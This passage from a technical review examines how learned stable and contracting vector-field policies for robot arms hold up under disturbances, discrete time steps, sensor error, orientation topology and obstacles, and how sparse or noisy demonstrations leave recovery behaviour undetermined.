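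Global asymptotic stability alone gives no such bound. Under $dx/dt=-x/(1+x^2)$, every trajectory converges to the goal at zero, but the speed towards it never exceeds 0.5. A steady push of 0.6 therefore carries the robot off to infinity from every start. SEDS avoids this because, without a push, the distance to the goal shrinks exponentially at a rate of at least some $\lambda$. Under a push of at most $d$, the robot therefore eventually stays within about $d/\lambda$ of the goal, though it may still stray far from the intended route.

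The bound for contracting plans also requires a fixed limit $d$ on the velocity error, which may not exist if the arm responds slowly. For example, a field's trajectories might circle the goal at 5 radians per second while contracting at $\alpha=1$ per second. If the arm's velocity lags behind the command with a time constant of 0.1 seconds, the arm spirals outwards, and its distance from the goal grows at a rate of about 0.8 per second. The velocity error grows with that distance, so no fixed $d$ limits it. With a time constant of 0.02 seconds, the arm converges. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard assume that the inner loop's output stays bounded when its input does. This assumption holds for both time constants, so it is not enough to prove that the whole robot is stable.

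Speed limits are easier to handle. In *Cooperative Mobile Manipulation using Learned Dynamical Systems*, Bakker, Böhmer and Alonso-Mora (2026) coordinate two simulated robots, each an arm on a wheeled base, by speeding up or slowing down their learned motions. Multiplying the whole velocity by a positive factor changes the timing but not the path, so in continuous time the plan still converges. Capping each joint's speed separately would also change the direction of motion. Bakker and colleagues add that the low-level controller, the arm's geometry and its constraints may still prevent the robot from reaching the goal.

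### A controller between the plan and the robot

Many commercial robots do not let users change the low-level controller. Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems*, therefore correct the velocity or position commands sent to it. Their architecture, $\mathcal{L}_1$-DS, has four layers:

1. A learned vector field generates a reference trajectory.
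2. A target selector picks the point on the reference that the robot should be at now.
3. A Lyapunov controller adds the smallest velocity that makes the gap to this target shrink at a set rate.
4. An adaptive controller estimates the remaining velocity error and subtracts it.

The Lyapunov controller is needed because a stable policy such as SEDS converges to the goal, but not necessarily to the intended trajectory. The target selector handles delays. If someone holds the hand still for two seconds during a stroke at 10 centimetres per second, a target that advances with time moves 20 centimetres ahead, and the hand cuts a corner to catch up. The selector compares the hand's last 40 positions with stretches of the reference, using dynamic time warping, and chooses the best match up to 50 points ahead. It never moves the target backwards, so if someone drags the hand back to repeat part of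 the task, the controller still pulls it towards the later target.

The adaptive layer predicts how the hand should move under the current commands. It treats the difference between the predicted and measured motion as a disturbance, then applies the opposite velocity through a filter that removes rapid fluctuations. A filter that lets through faster changes cancels disturbances better but also lets through more noise.

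Pathak and colleagues prove that the robot stays inside a tube around the reference. When the Lyapunov function is squared distance, the tube's radius can be as close to the initial gap as the designer wants, as long as the filter is fast enough and the time between updates is short enough. The proof assumes that the learned field is bounded and changes gradually, that the Lyapunov controller works without disturbances, and that the velocity error is bounded and changes gradually with the robot's position. It also uses a target determined by elapsed time. The experiments use the selector instead and include disturbances that jump, so the theorem does not cover them.

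In these experiments, a simulated point traces ten of the handwriting motions. With perfect execution, the point moves exactly as commanded apart from pulses that the researchers add to its velocity. With imperfect execution, the point is a mass that a conventional feedback controller pushes along, and disturbances act on its acceleration or directly on its velocity. The table gives the DTW distance from the reference as a fraction of the distance for SEDS alone:

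| Disturbance | SEDS with Lyapunov controller | SEDS with Lyapunov and adaptive controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect execution, velocity pulses | 0.080 | 0.014 |
| Imperfect, oscillating acceleration | 0.256 | 0.011 |
| Imperfect, constant velocity error | 0.322 | 0.028 |
| Imperfect, oscillating velocity error | 0.447 | 0.258 |
| Imperfect, oscillating acceleration and velocity pulses | 0.264 | 0.067 |

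The comparison between the two columns is more informative than the comparison with SEDS alone, because SEDS was not designed to return to a particular trajectory. The adaptive layer reduced the error by a factor of 1.7 to 23 and helped least against the oscillating velocity error.

The score uses the policy's own rollout from the average demonstrated start as its reference, so a policy can score perfectly even if that rollout misses its target. Pathak and colleagues leave it to future work to address errors in the learned field and to run tests on real robot arms.

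### Time steps

A computer reads the state, chooses a velocity and keeps it until the next reading. The field $dx/dt=-50x$ contracts at 50 per second with $\alpha=1$, which looks like an excellent guarantee. With steps of 0.05 seconds, however, the next position is

$$x+0.05\,(-50x)=-1.5x .$$

With steps of 0.05 seconds, the robot overshoots the goal and ends each step further away than before. After ten steps, an error of 1 millimetre has grown to about 5.8 centimetres. The robot converges only if the steps are shorter than 0.04 seconds. Faster contraction reduces the effect of disturbances but requires more frequent updates.

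How short the steps must be depends on more than the contraction rate. The circling field above contracts at only 1 per second, but each straight step carries the robot slightly outwards from its curved path, and the motion diverges if the steps are longer than 0.077 seconds. A plan that approaches the goal at constant speed has a milder problem. At 10 centimetres per second and 0.05 seconds per step, the hand moves 5 millimetres at a time, so it moves back and forth across the goal unless it slows down.

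Bakker and colleagues warn that speeding up a learned motion can cause overshooting. They allow up to three times the learned speed, which increases the contraction rate by the same factor. Their simulations use steps of 0.1 seconds, so a field $dx/dt=-\gamma x$ would become unstable if $\gamma$ exceeded 20 per second after the speed-up. Calculating the planned path in smaller steps between sensor readings removes the numerical error, but the robot still can't react to a push until the next reading.

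### What the robot measures

The theorems assume that the state $x$ is known. Schoellig and colleagues explain that, in practice, sensors give an output that depends on the state and on noise, while many learning-based control methods assume that the state itself is available.

A constant sensor error shifts the robot's stopping point by the same distance. If the sensors report $x+b$ instead of $x$, the robot follows $f(x+b)$ and stops where the reported position matches the goal. If a camera places a cup 2 centimetres too far to the left, the hand stops 2 centimetres too far to the left, and faster contraction only gets it there sooner.

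Bakker and colleagues tested their two robots with random errors in the measured state, with standard deviations of 5 millimetres for the position of each base and 0.005 radians for its heading and the arm joints. They used two kinds of learned field. The first pulls the robot towards the demonstrated curve. Its success rate was 98% in two of the three tasks but fell from 91% to 79% in the third. The second, PUMA, pulls the robot towards the goal, and its success rates fell from 96–100% to 82–87%. Bakker and colleagues attribute the larger drop partly to PUMA's lack of a pull towards the demonstrated motion. But PUMA's rollouts also take about three times as long to compute, and the noisy test limited planning to one second per update, so noise wasn't the only cause.

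The state must also contain everything that matters for the task. If it consists only of joint angles, moving a can after the demonstrations leaves the vector field unchanged, so the arm will converge to the can's old position. One solution is to measure the hand's position relative to the can. The goal then moves with the can, and the can's motion acts as a disturbance. By the same bound as before, a hand with $\gamma=2$ and $\alpha=1$ may trail a can on a conveyor belt moving at 0.1 metres per second by up to 5 centimetres.

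It is harder to say what the guarantee covers when the policy uses camera images. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues give a contracting policy an image of the object as an extra input, and the resulting field is meant to contract for each fixed image. If the robot takes a new image at every step, its own movement changes the image.

Suppose a robot hand follows $dx/dt=-2(x-c)$, where $x$ is the hand's position and $c$ is the camera's estimate of a cup's position. If the estimate is fixed, the distance between them shrinks at a rate of 2 per second. But when the hand partly hides the cup, the estimate may shift with the hand. If the estimate shifts by half a centimetre for every centimetre the hand moves, the contraction rate falls to 1 per second. If it shifts by more than a centimetre, the hand moves away from its resting point. A proof for this loop would have to limit how strongly the image-processing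 network reacts to the robot's own motion, which proving contraction for each fixed image doesn't do.

### Why orientations allow no global guarantee

A robot hand has an orientation as well as a position, and the shape of the space of orientations rules out a global guarantee. The simplest case is a joint that can turn all the way round. If its goal is asymptotically stable, the velocity on either side must point back towards the goal, so it has opposite signs on the two sides. A continuous velocity must then pass through zero somewhere on the rest of the circle, and the joint can come to rest there, away from the goal. The earlier field $d\theta/dt=1-\cos\theta$ has no second rest point, but only because its goal is not stable.

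*A topological obstruction to continuous global stabilization of rotational motion* (Bhat and Bernstein, 2000) proves a general result which implies that no continuous vector field on the space of three-dimensional orientations has a globally asymptotically stable rest point, however much data or network capacity is available. Contraction over the whole space is also impossible, since it would imply such a rest point. The argument follows a closed loop of orientations, such as the one a hand passes through as it makes one full turn about a vertical axis. If the goal were globally asymptotically stable, the motion would carry every orientation on this loop close to the goal within some finite time. This would continuously deform the loop into a tiny one, which could then shrink to a point. But the loop of a single full turn cannot shrink to a point in the space of orientations, just as a full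 twist in a belt cannot be removed by moving the ends without turning them.

A continuous policy can achieve *almost global* stability at best. Zhang, Jin and Su (2022), in *A perspective on Attitude Control Issues and Techniques*, define this as convergence from every orientation outside a set with zero volume. *Quaternions and Attitude Representation* (2017) mentions controllers for which this set is a two-dimensional surface in the three-dimensional space of orientations.

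A randomly chosen start has zero probability of lying exactly on such a surface, but convergence from nearby starts can be very slow. Almost global stability therefore gives no single time limit that covers every converging start. For example, under $d\theta/dt=-\sin\theta$, a joint converges to zero from every angle except exactly 180 degrees. It comes within 90 degrees of the goal in 0.9 seconds from 135 degrees, 4.7 seconds from 179 degrees, and 9.3 seconds from 179.99 degrees.

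A policy could instead always turn the shorter way, switching direction suddenly at 180 degrees. Zhang and colleagues explain that arbitrarily small measurement errors can defeat such a rule. If the joint is near 180 degrees and the reading keeps flipping between 179 and 181, the command reverses each time and the joint may stay where it is. *Hybrid Kinematic Control for Rigid Body Pose Stabilization using Dual Quaternions* (2017) describes the same obstruction for position and orientation together, and warns that this repeated switching can also disturb the position.

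The usual remedy is to give the policy memory. *Quaternion-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Global Attitude Tracking* (Mayhew, Sanfelice and Teel, 2010) combines continuous control with switching. In the joint example, the policy would store its current direction and reverse only when the remaining turn exceeds, say, 200 degrees. A reading error of a few degrees then can't cause repeated reversals, although the joint sometimes takes the longer way round. Because the velocity now depends on the stored direction as well as the orientation, the policy is no longer a vector field on the space of orientations.

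The choice of coordinates can cause a separate problem. Quaternions describe an orientation with four numbers, and reversing all four signs gives the same orientation. A controller that treats only one of these two quaternions as the goal can turn a hand through 358 degrees when it was 2 degrees from the goal orientation. Control theorists call this *unwinding*.

Learned policies for full hand poses often use flat coordinates relative to the goal. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (Vats, Xia and Figueroa, 2026) uses them on a real arm. These coordinates jump when the hand is rotated half a turn from the goal, so a stability proof that uses them doesn't describe a continuous motion across that boundary. Many tasks never come near the boundary. The problem also doesn't arise for a joint with hard stops, because its angles form an interval rather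 than a circle.

### Obstacles

An obstacle creates a similar problem for ordinary positions. In the plane, a loop around a post cannot shrink to a point without crossing the post. Any continuous field that keeps every trajectory off the post therefore has some starting points from which the robot never reaches a stable goal.

#### How avoidance creates false rest points

Many methods correct a learned field only near an obstacle. A *barrier filter* uses the distance $h(x)$ to the obstacle's surface. It chooses the velocity $u$ closest to the planned $f(x)$ that satisfies

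$$\nabla h(x)\cdot u\ge-k\,h(x)$$

for some positive constant $k$. Far from the obstacle, this condition rarely matters. At the surface, where $h=0$, it forbids any motion into the obstacle. If the planned velocity points straight at the surface, the filter removes all of it and the robot stops. *Modulation* instead weakens the part of the velocity that points towards the obstacle and strengthens the part along its surface. In a head-on approach there is nothing along the surface to strengthen, so the robot stops here too.

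The learned field determines whether this stop affects one path or many. Suppose the goal is at the origin and a round post of radius 1 is centered at $(3,0)$. Under $du/dt=-u$, $dv/dt=-v$, a robot approaching from the right exactly along the $u$-axis stops at $(4,0)$, but one slightly to one side slides around the post and reaches the goal.

Now strengthen the sideways pull, so that $dv/dt=-5v$. Without the post, this field is globally asymptotically stable and contracts with $\alpha=1$. At the post, let $\varphi$ be the angle from the point $(4,0)$, measured around the post's centre. A robot held at the surface by the barrier filter slides according to

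$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt}=\sin\varphi\,(3-4\cos\varphi).$$

For angles of less than about 41 degrees on either side, the robot slides back to $(4,0)$ and stays there, because the same sideways contraction that would return a displaced robot to its route pulls it to that point.

Two papers analyse barrier filters that also include a Lyapunov condition for reaching the goal. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) shows that unwanted rest points can attract nearby trajectories even in simple systems. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) describes where all the rest points lie and how the choice of a parameter can remove the unwanted ones or confine them near the goal.

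#### Checking the rest of the route

Vats and colleagues replace the current distance to the obstacle with the smallest distance along the rest of the planned route:

$$S(x)=\min_{0\le\tau\le T}h\bigl(\phi_\tau(x)\bigr),$$

where $\phi_\tau(x)$ is the planned position after time $\tau$. If $S(x)$ is negative, the plan leads into the obstacle even if the robot is still far away. Computing such a value for a system with freely chosen inputs means searching over all possible inputs. A dynamical-system policy has only one future from each state, so a single rollout is enough.

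The certificate assumes that the field has a single rest point to which trajectories converge, that the robot stays within a small distance of that point after a known time $T$, and that no obstacle lies within that distance. The stability guarantee replaces a check over unlimited time with a check over a finite rollout, and faster convergence shortens that rollout.

The states with $S\ge0$ are exactly those from which the unmodified plan never hits the obstacle. In one simulation, a spiral path passed close to an obstacle without touching it. The filter based on $S$ never intervened, while an ordinary barrier filter intervened in 4% of the steps and modulation in 28%.

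On a real seven-joint arm performing three tasks, including pouring, the filter based on $S$ started correcting 0.9 to 2.1 seconds before the closest approach, while the ordinary filter started about 0.1 seconds before. Neither caused a collision, so the test shows earlier and mostly smoother avoidance rather than fewer collisions.

To keep the robot from getting stuck when it meets an obstacle head-on, Vats and colleagues require its velocity to satisfy both the ordinary barrier condition and a similar condition on $S$. At the stopping point, $S$ is negative and the second condition requires it to increase, so the robot has to move along the surface. In their simulation with a star-shaped obstacle, all the robots reached the goal with this method, while many got stuck with the ordinary filter.

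This is consistent with the argument about loops because the filtered velocity is discontinuous. Where the route could pass the obstacle on either side, the filter chooses one by a fixed rule, and the velocity jumps there. Vats and colleagues state that this doesn't affect convergence. But their theorem covers the unmodified plan, and they don't prove that the two conditions are always compatible or that the corrected motion always reaches the goal.

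On the real arm, the guarantee also doesn't cover collisions with the elbow, because $S$ uses only the position of the hand. For a neural vector field, a second network approximates $S$, and the approximation errors weaken the certificate. Vats and colleagues also had the arm avoid a ball that a person moved by hand, but each calculation assumed the ball would stay still for the rest of the route. They leave multiple obstacles to future work.

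Tracking errors require an additional margin. In the earlier example, a contracting plan kept the robot within 5 centimetres of its rollout. So if the filter doesn't intervene, requiring $S(x)$ to be more than 5 centimetres keeps the measured point on the robot clear of a stationary obstacle. Without a bound on tracking error, the designer could not tell from stability alone how large this margin has to be.

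#### Bending a contracting field

In *Diffeomorphic Obstacle Avoidance for Contractive Dynamical Systems via Implicit Representations*, Simmoteit, Schillinger and Rozo (2025) aim to keep the field contracting as it bends around an obstacle. Adding a velocity that pushes the robot away could destroy contraction, so they use the distance to the obstacle to construct a diffeomorphism and transform the contracting field with it. As with the invertible layers in SCDS, the transformed field still contracts, but the overshoot constant may be larger.

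Simmoteit and colleagues conclude that the new field contracts globally. This can't be true throughout the free space around a post, because motion from every free position would then lead to the goal. The proof applies only where the required diffeomorphism exists, and it may not exist near the obstacle's surface, where the construction's barrier term grows without limit.

In tests on a handwriting motion, one version of the method stayed closer to the original route than modulation did. The DTW distance between the routes with and without the obstacle was 104, compared with 199 for modulation. But this version also turned more sharply, as the path's maximum curvature changed by 23.6, compared with 9.7 for modulation.

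The method uses distances from the whole arm and can include an object in the gripper. When the arm carried a plate in a kitchen experiment, leaving the plate out of the distance calculation could lead to a collision. In another experiment, a person moved one of the arm's joints and later its hand, and both times the arm returned to its undisturbed path.

A concave obstacle can still trap the robot, as an arc-shaped one did in a simulation. Simmoteit and colleagues therefore consider the method reliable only for convex obstacles. They also warn that if the updates are too slow, a single step can put the robot inside an obstacle.

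When the obstacle is another robot, changing the timing may be enough to avoid a collision. Bakker and colleagues simulate both robots' motions 30 seconds ahead, choose compatible routes and adjust the speeds along them. With this method, the robots succeeded in 91% to 100% of runs across three tasks. In one task, one robot wiped a table while the other waited to put a cup on the clean part. The success rate of barrier filters dropped sharply in this task, partly because avoiding the table and avoiding the other robot could require conflicting motions, and partly because the filters did not enforce the order of the two jobs.

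## What sparse and noisy demonstrations leave undetermined

Even a robot that follows its plan exactly, with perfect sensors and no obstacles, can recover from a push quite differently from the person it imitates. A stability or contraction constraint excludes many bad vector fields, but a few demonstrations often don't determine which of the remaining ones to use.

### Two fields that fit equally well

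Let $x$ and $y$ be the coordinates of a robot's hand above a table, with the goal at the origin. The only demonstration runs along the $x$-axis and follows $dx/dt=-x$, with time in seconds. Both of these fields reproduce it exactly:

$$\text{fast:}\quad \frac{dx}{dt}=-x,\;\; \frac{dy}{dt}=-y \qquad\qquad \text{slow:}\quad \frac{dx}{dt}=-x,\;\; \frac{dy}{dt}=-0.01\,y .$$

The two fields agree along the demonstration because $y$ is zero there. Under both, the goal is globally asymptotically stable and trajectories contract with $\alpha=1$. But if someone pushes the hand 4 centimetres sideways, the displacement halves in 0.7 seconds under the fast field and in 69 seconds under the slow one. Three seconds after the push, the hand has covered 95% of its remaining distance along the $x$-axis under both fields, but it is 2 millimetres from the demonstrated line under the fast field and 3.9 centimetres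 under the slow one.

Many other fields fit just as well. In fact,

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-x+cy,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-ky$$

reproduces the demonstration for every $c$ and $k$. *Identifiability Analysis of Linear Ordinary Differential Equation Systems with a Single Trajectory* (2021) calls such a set, whose members all produce the same trajectory from the same start, an *unidentifiable class*. Stability requires $k>0$, and contraction with $\alpha=1$ requires $k>c^2/4$. Each condition removes part of the plane of possible $(c,k)$ pairs and leaves an unbounded region.

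The training loss is the same throughout that region, so $k$ may keep its initial value, like the unused weight in the earlier two-unit network. A penalty on large coefficients, such as the one Abyaneh and Lin use, would push it towards the smallest value that the stability constraint allows.

An *invariant subspace* is a line, plane or larger flat space that trajectories starting in it never leave. A single complete, noise-free trajectory determines a linear field only if it starts outside every invariant subspace smaller than the whole space (Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus, 2025, *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations*). The $x$-axis is invariant under both fields above, so a demonstration along it doesn't determine which field produced it.

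One demonstration starting at $(1,1)$ would be enough to identify the slow field among linear fields. Under the fast field, every trajectory follows a straight line to the goal, so one demonstration determines the field only along that line. Identifying the fast field therefore takes two demonstrations along different lines.

Simchowitz and colleagues' pair of systems relies on a similar gap, since its demonstrations also stay on a line. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) gives a corresponding result for linear systems with control inputs, where one experiment does not constrain the dynamics outside the subspace it visits.

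Neural policies are far more flexible than linear fields. Casolo and colleagues cite a result that identifying a system from a general nonlinear class requires trajectories covering essentially the entire state space. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that training has found the demonstrator's rule. In one of Casolo and colleagues' examples, the estimated system matched the observed trajectories well, but its coefficients were wrong.

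### Where the recovery comes from

When the demonstrations don't determine how a policy recovers, the model's form and settings do. *Single-Shot Learning of Stable Dynamical Systems for Long-Horizon Manipulation Tasks* reports that in SNDS, motion in regions without demonstrations depends mostly on the learned Lyapunov function. Abyaneh and Lin found that raising the degree of their polynomials brought the policy closer to the demonstrations but produced more complicated paths far from them.

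Sometimes an engineer sets the recovery speed directly. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *POIL*, control an object through ten points on the part that matters for the task, such as a mug's handle. At each moment, their controller finds the demonstrated configuration closest to the current one and gives point $i$ the velocity

$$v_i=\dot x_i^*+\eta\,(x_i^*-x_i),$$

where $x_i^*$ and $\dot x_i^*$ are the point's position and velocity in that configuration. It then finds the rigid motion of the object that best matches these velocities. For the straight demonstration above, $\eta$ plays the role of $k$. Kim and colleagues set it to 3 in all their experiments, which would halve a sideways displacement in 0.23 seconds if time is in seconds.

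This choice is reasonable for smooth reaching in open space, where nearby starting points need similar motions, many return paths are acceptable, and the main harm from a wrong value of $k$ is lost time.

The value of $k$ matters much more in a narrow passage. Suppose a robot must insert a peg to the bottom of a hole 2 centimetres deep, with 1 millimetre of clearance. Someone pushes the peg 1 centimetre sideways when its tip is 10 centimetres from the bottom. At the demonstrated speed, the tip reaches the mouth of the hole 1.6 seconds later. It is still 2 millimetres off with $k=1$ and 9.8 millimetres off with $k=0.01$, so it hits the rim in both cases.

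The peg enters the hole only if $k$ is at least 1.43, or at least 5.7 if the push comes when the tip is only 3 centimetres from the bottom. A person would probably stop advancing until the peg lined up again. No linear field can do that on both sides of the axis, and a demonstration that stays on the axis contains no example of it.

Contact can reverse the correct direction of motion. A jammed peg, for example, may have to move back out, away from the goal. SEDS rules out such a retreat everywhere. More flexible stable policies can represent some retreats, but a demonstration in which nothing jammed contains no example of one to learn from.

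Tasks with several stages need a rule for choosing the stage as well as a way to recover within each one. *Single-Shot Learning* splits a demonstration wherever the gripper opens or closes and trains a separate SNDS policy for each segment. The robot switches to the next policy when its hand is close enough to the end of the current segment, whether or not the hand still holds the object.

The closest-configuration rule in POIL has a different weakness. If a motion enters a slot and leaves by the same route, each position on that route occurs at two moments in the demonstration, and the rule doesn't determine which one applies.

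### One demonstration or fifty

Kim and colleagues compared policies trained on one and on fifty demonstrations. Point Policy is a behaviour-cloning method that also represents objects as points. Instant Policy receives one demonstration at test time, but its developers trained it beforehand on a large synthetic dataset. The table gives success rates in percent over 100 trials. The first number in each cell is for starts inside the region where the researchers collected the fifty demonstrations, and the second is for starts outside it:

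| Policy | Demonstrations | Placing a cube | Inserting a mug | Reshelving a book | Hanging a bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Policy | 1 | 100 / 54 | 33 / 25 | 71 / 31 | 51 / 45 |
| Point Policy | 50 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 84 | 100 / 57 | 100 / 100 |
| Instant Policy | 1 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 3 | 23 / 19 |
| POIL | 1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Fifty demonstrations were enough for Point Policy from starts inside the region they covered, but not for the mug and book tasks from starts outside it. In the mug task, its success rate fell as the starts moved further from that region.

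Instant Policy shows how much depends on the assumption used to fill in what the demonstrations leave out. Its synthetic training data consist mainly of straight motions between waypoints, which suit the cube. But a mug has to follow the demonstrated route, without shortcuts, for its handle to end up on the rack. Kim and colleagues suspect that this mismatch explains the failures, though they didn't isolate the cause.

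POIL's perfect scores come from favourable conditions. Every policy received the exact positions of the points and moved the object directly, without an arm or a grasp. A trial succeeded if the object ended within 1 centimetre of its demonstrated final position, which is close to what a convergent controller guarantees if nothing blocks the way. The stability proof covers only the final phase, when the closest demonstrated configuration is the goal.

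With the complete system, a simulated arm hung a mug that was lying on its side in 39 of 50 trials. Seven of the eleven failures came from misidentifying the handle, three from finding no usable grasp, and one from hitting the floor. A real arm, with a person placing the mug in the gripper, succeeded in 6 of 10 trials. Three of the four failures were tracking errors, and in the fourth the arm could not reach the required pose.

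*Single-Shot Learning* trained its policies on one demonstration per task. When putting a ketchup bottle into a drawer in simulation, the stable policies completed every trial with sensor noise and 80% of trials with both noise and pushes. Cloned policies trained on the same segments completed 97% and 60%, respectively. But when fitting a nut over a rod with noise and pushes, both kinds of policy completed the first stage in 70% of trials. The stability guarantee doesn't ensure that a policy reaches its goal before the time limit.

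Stable methods also differ from one another when data are scarce. Abyaneh and Lin trained several on a single wave-shaped handwriting demonstration. Their polynomial policy followed it, while SEDS and LPV-DS strayed from it. They show only one rollout per method and give no error figures. SEDS and LPV-DS both have to fit a mixture of several Gaussians, and one demonstration provides little data for that.

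### Noise in positions and velocities

Most methods for learning stable dynamical systems fit velocities or other derivatives, as Sochopoulos, Gienger and Vijayakumar (2024) observe in *Learning Deep Dynamical Systems using Stable Neural ODEs*. If the robot records only positions, someone has to compute the velocities from them. Suppose each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, and the readings are 10 milliseconds apart. The difference between two neighbouring readings then has an error of $\sqrt2$ millimetres, so the velocity has an error of

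$$\frac{\sqrt2\ \text{mm}}{0.01\ \text{s}}\approx141\ \text{mm/s}.$$

Suppose a hand's position is recorded 100 times a second, and each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. A speed computed from two successive readings then has an error of about 141 millimetres per second, which is more than the speed of a hand moving at 100 millimetres per second. Taking readings ten times as often makes the error ten times larger. Fitting a straight line through eleven successive readings at the original rate reduces the error to about 9.5 millimetres per second, but also blurs any real change of speed within that tenth of a second.

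Collecting more readings doesn't necessarily help, because the same reading error affects both the recorded position and the computed velocity. In the demonstration along the $x$-axis, the true $y$ is always zero. When one reading of $y$ is 1 millimetre too high, the next is zero on average, so the computed velocity between them averages $-100$ millimetres per second. A regression therefore returns $k=100$ per second.

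If we instead compute each velocity from the previous reading to the current one, the sign flips and the regression gives $k=-100$, an unstable field. A stability constraint would replace this with the smallest $k$ it permits. Computing the velocity from the readings on either side of the current one gives $k=0$. Three ordinary ways of processing the same recording thus give three different values of $k$, none of which reflects the demonstrator's behavior.

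Fitting whole rollouts to the recorded positions, as SCDS does, avoids this step and leaves an error of 1 millimetre per point. But the fit still doesn't determine $k$, because the rollout from $(1,0)$ is the same for every $k$. If the rollout starts from a noisy first reading, a large $k$ fits best because it corrects the error in that reading fastest.

There is little direct evidence on noise. *Scalable and Efficient Continual Learning from Demonstration* (2023) describes stable neural models that accurately learned a couple of handwriting motions after the researchers added noise to the recordings and then smoothed them. It shows this only in plots and leaves a quantitative analysis to future work. Abyaneh and Lin added errors of up to a few centimetres to recorded positions and call their method's robustness moderate. Their results also varied more between training runs.

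Smoothing requires judging what the demonstrator meant. *Single-Shot Learning* notes that an abrupt movement may be intentional or noise. Its method keeps only the waypoints needed to reconstruct the path within a set error, which reduced the ketchup demonstration from 230 points to 25. Along with noise, this removes any deliberate movement smaller than that error.

### Demonstrations that disagree

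Independent measurement errors tend to cancel when averaged over many demonstrations, but differences in how people do the task don't. If one person passes a point at 10 centimetres per second and another at 30, a least-squares fit returns 20. That is harmless in most reaching tasks, though Sochopoulos and colleagues warn that speeding up the demonstrations can lead to a completely different model. Averaging does more harm when half of the demonstrators pass a post on the left and half on the right, because the average path leads into the post. More demonstrations from the same people only make the estimate of that average more precise.

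### A wrong goal

In many stable methods, the user supplies the goal, often the last recorded position. *Single-Shot Learning* uses the hand's position when the gripper opens or closes as the goal. An error in that one reading shifts the end point of every trajectory by the same amount, and smoothing the rest of the path doesn't correct it.

Averaging the end points of several demonstrations reduces the error if the individual errors are independent. If those errors have a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, the average of 25 end points is typically off by about 2 millimetres. But if a badly calibrated camera shifts every recording by 10 millimetres in the same direction, the average is still 10 millimetres off.

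### Errors in the observed state

An error in the recorded state also distorts the relation between state and action. Suppose the demonstrator corrects sideways errors with $k=1$, and a separate sensor measures the velocity accurately. The hand's true sideways position varies with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, and the position sensor adds an independent error of the same size. A regression then returns

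$$k=\frac{2^2}{2^2+2^2}=0.5 ,$$

however many readings it uses. Noise accounts for half of the variation in the readings, so the demonstrator seems to react only half as strongly.

For small everyday deviations measured with the same sensor, the policy gives the best linear prediction of the demonstrator's action. After a 5-centimetre push, however, almost all of the sensor reading is real displacement rather than noise. The demonstrator would return at 50 millimetres per second, but the policy returns at 25 millimetres per second.

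Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, study a related problem in which the expert also reacts to something, such as how slippery a road is, that the learner can observe only through a noisy indicator. Using the indicator usually helps if conditions stay the same. If the sensors or the surroundings change after training, cloning can be biased whether or not it uses the indicator, and more demonstrations don't remove the bias.

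CausIL estimates the action the expert would take most often in a given state across all hidden conditions. It requires the indicator and the previous state to contain enough information about the hidden factor, and it is most reliable when that factor's overall distribution stays about the same.

In simulations, CausIL's error changed little when the sensors or the dynamics changed. It also did better than cloning in a test that combined real intensive-care measurements with simulated treatment decisions. Bo and Ghassami scored single decisions, so these tests don't measure how errors grow in a rollout.

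### Why the certificate stays the same

None of these errors affects a guarantee that follows from the policy's form, as in SEDS and SCDS. Abyaneh and colleagues point out that SCDS remains contractive even when training is imperfect or disrupted. The guarantee would hold even if SCDS were trained on random numbers instead of recorded positions.

Noise can strengthen the stability certificate. In the example above, one way of computing velocities gave $k=100$. Since the motion along $x$ contracts at 1 per second, that field has a certified rate of 1 per second, while the slow field has a rate of 0.01. If the demonstrator recovered slowly, the field fitted to noise would be a less accurate imitation despite its higher certified rate.

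When stability is enforced through penalties or numerical solvers, the guarantee depends more on the data. Fitting a noisy recording may require a contorted vector field, which makes stability violations like those of Abyaneh and Lin's most complex polynomials more likely. The SCDS loss bound includes the fit to the demonstrations, so random noise can raise it, but an error that shifts every recording and its goal by the same amount does not.

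Testing the policy on held-out demonstrations reveals more only if they start in new places. The fast and slow fields would fit another recording along the $x$-axis equally well, but a recording that starts 4 centimetres to the side would distinguish them within a second or two.

### What uncertainty estimates add

A *Gaussian process* predicts a value at each point, along with a variance that grows with distance from the data. In *Learning Stable Nonparametric Dynamical Systems with Gaussian Process Regression*, Xiao, Lederer and Hirche (2020) use one Gaussian process to predict the robot's next position and another to construct a Lyapunov function that decreases along the recorded motions. If the predicted step would increase this function, the method makes the smallest correction it can find that decreases the function. They prove that the corrected model is globally asymptotically stable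 and reproduces the training data exactly.

On 24 handwriting motions, the area between the recorded and simulated paths averaged 416 with a flexible Lyapunov function, compared with 1,820 and 2,377 with two less flexible ones.

Exact reproduction requires noise-free data, because the model would otherwise copy every reading error. Some of the handwriting recordings also cross, so the same position leads to different next positions. Xiao and colleagues kept only every tenth point to avoid these conflicts. They argue that requiring noise-free data is a mild restriction when data are sparse, and leave noisy data to future work. The usual remedy, adding a noise term, would let the model smooth its training data instead of reproducing them exactly.

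Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour away from the demonstrations depends strongly on the model's settings. Far from the data, the model's prediction for the next position tends to zero, which is the goal position. The model can therefore predict that the robot jumps to the goal in one step, which satisfies the stability condition but is impossible for any arm. Xiao and colleagues also note that trajectories generally don't converge to the demonstrated ones.

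They don't use the variance, though they suggest it could show where the model needs more data. A robot could also slow down where the variance is high. This preserves convergence as long as the factor scaling its velocity stays above some positive minimum. Stopping there would be more cautious, but it would create new rest points, and the global convergence guarantee would no longer hold.

But the variance also depends on assumptions that the demonstrations may not test. In a common type of Gaussian process, a length $\ell$ sets how quickly predictions become unrelated as $y$ changes. If the recordings cover the $x$-axis densely and without noise, the variance at a sideways distance $y$ is

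$$1-e^{-y^2/\ell^2}$$

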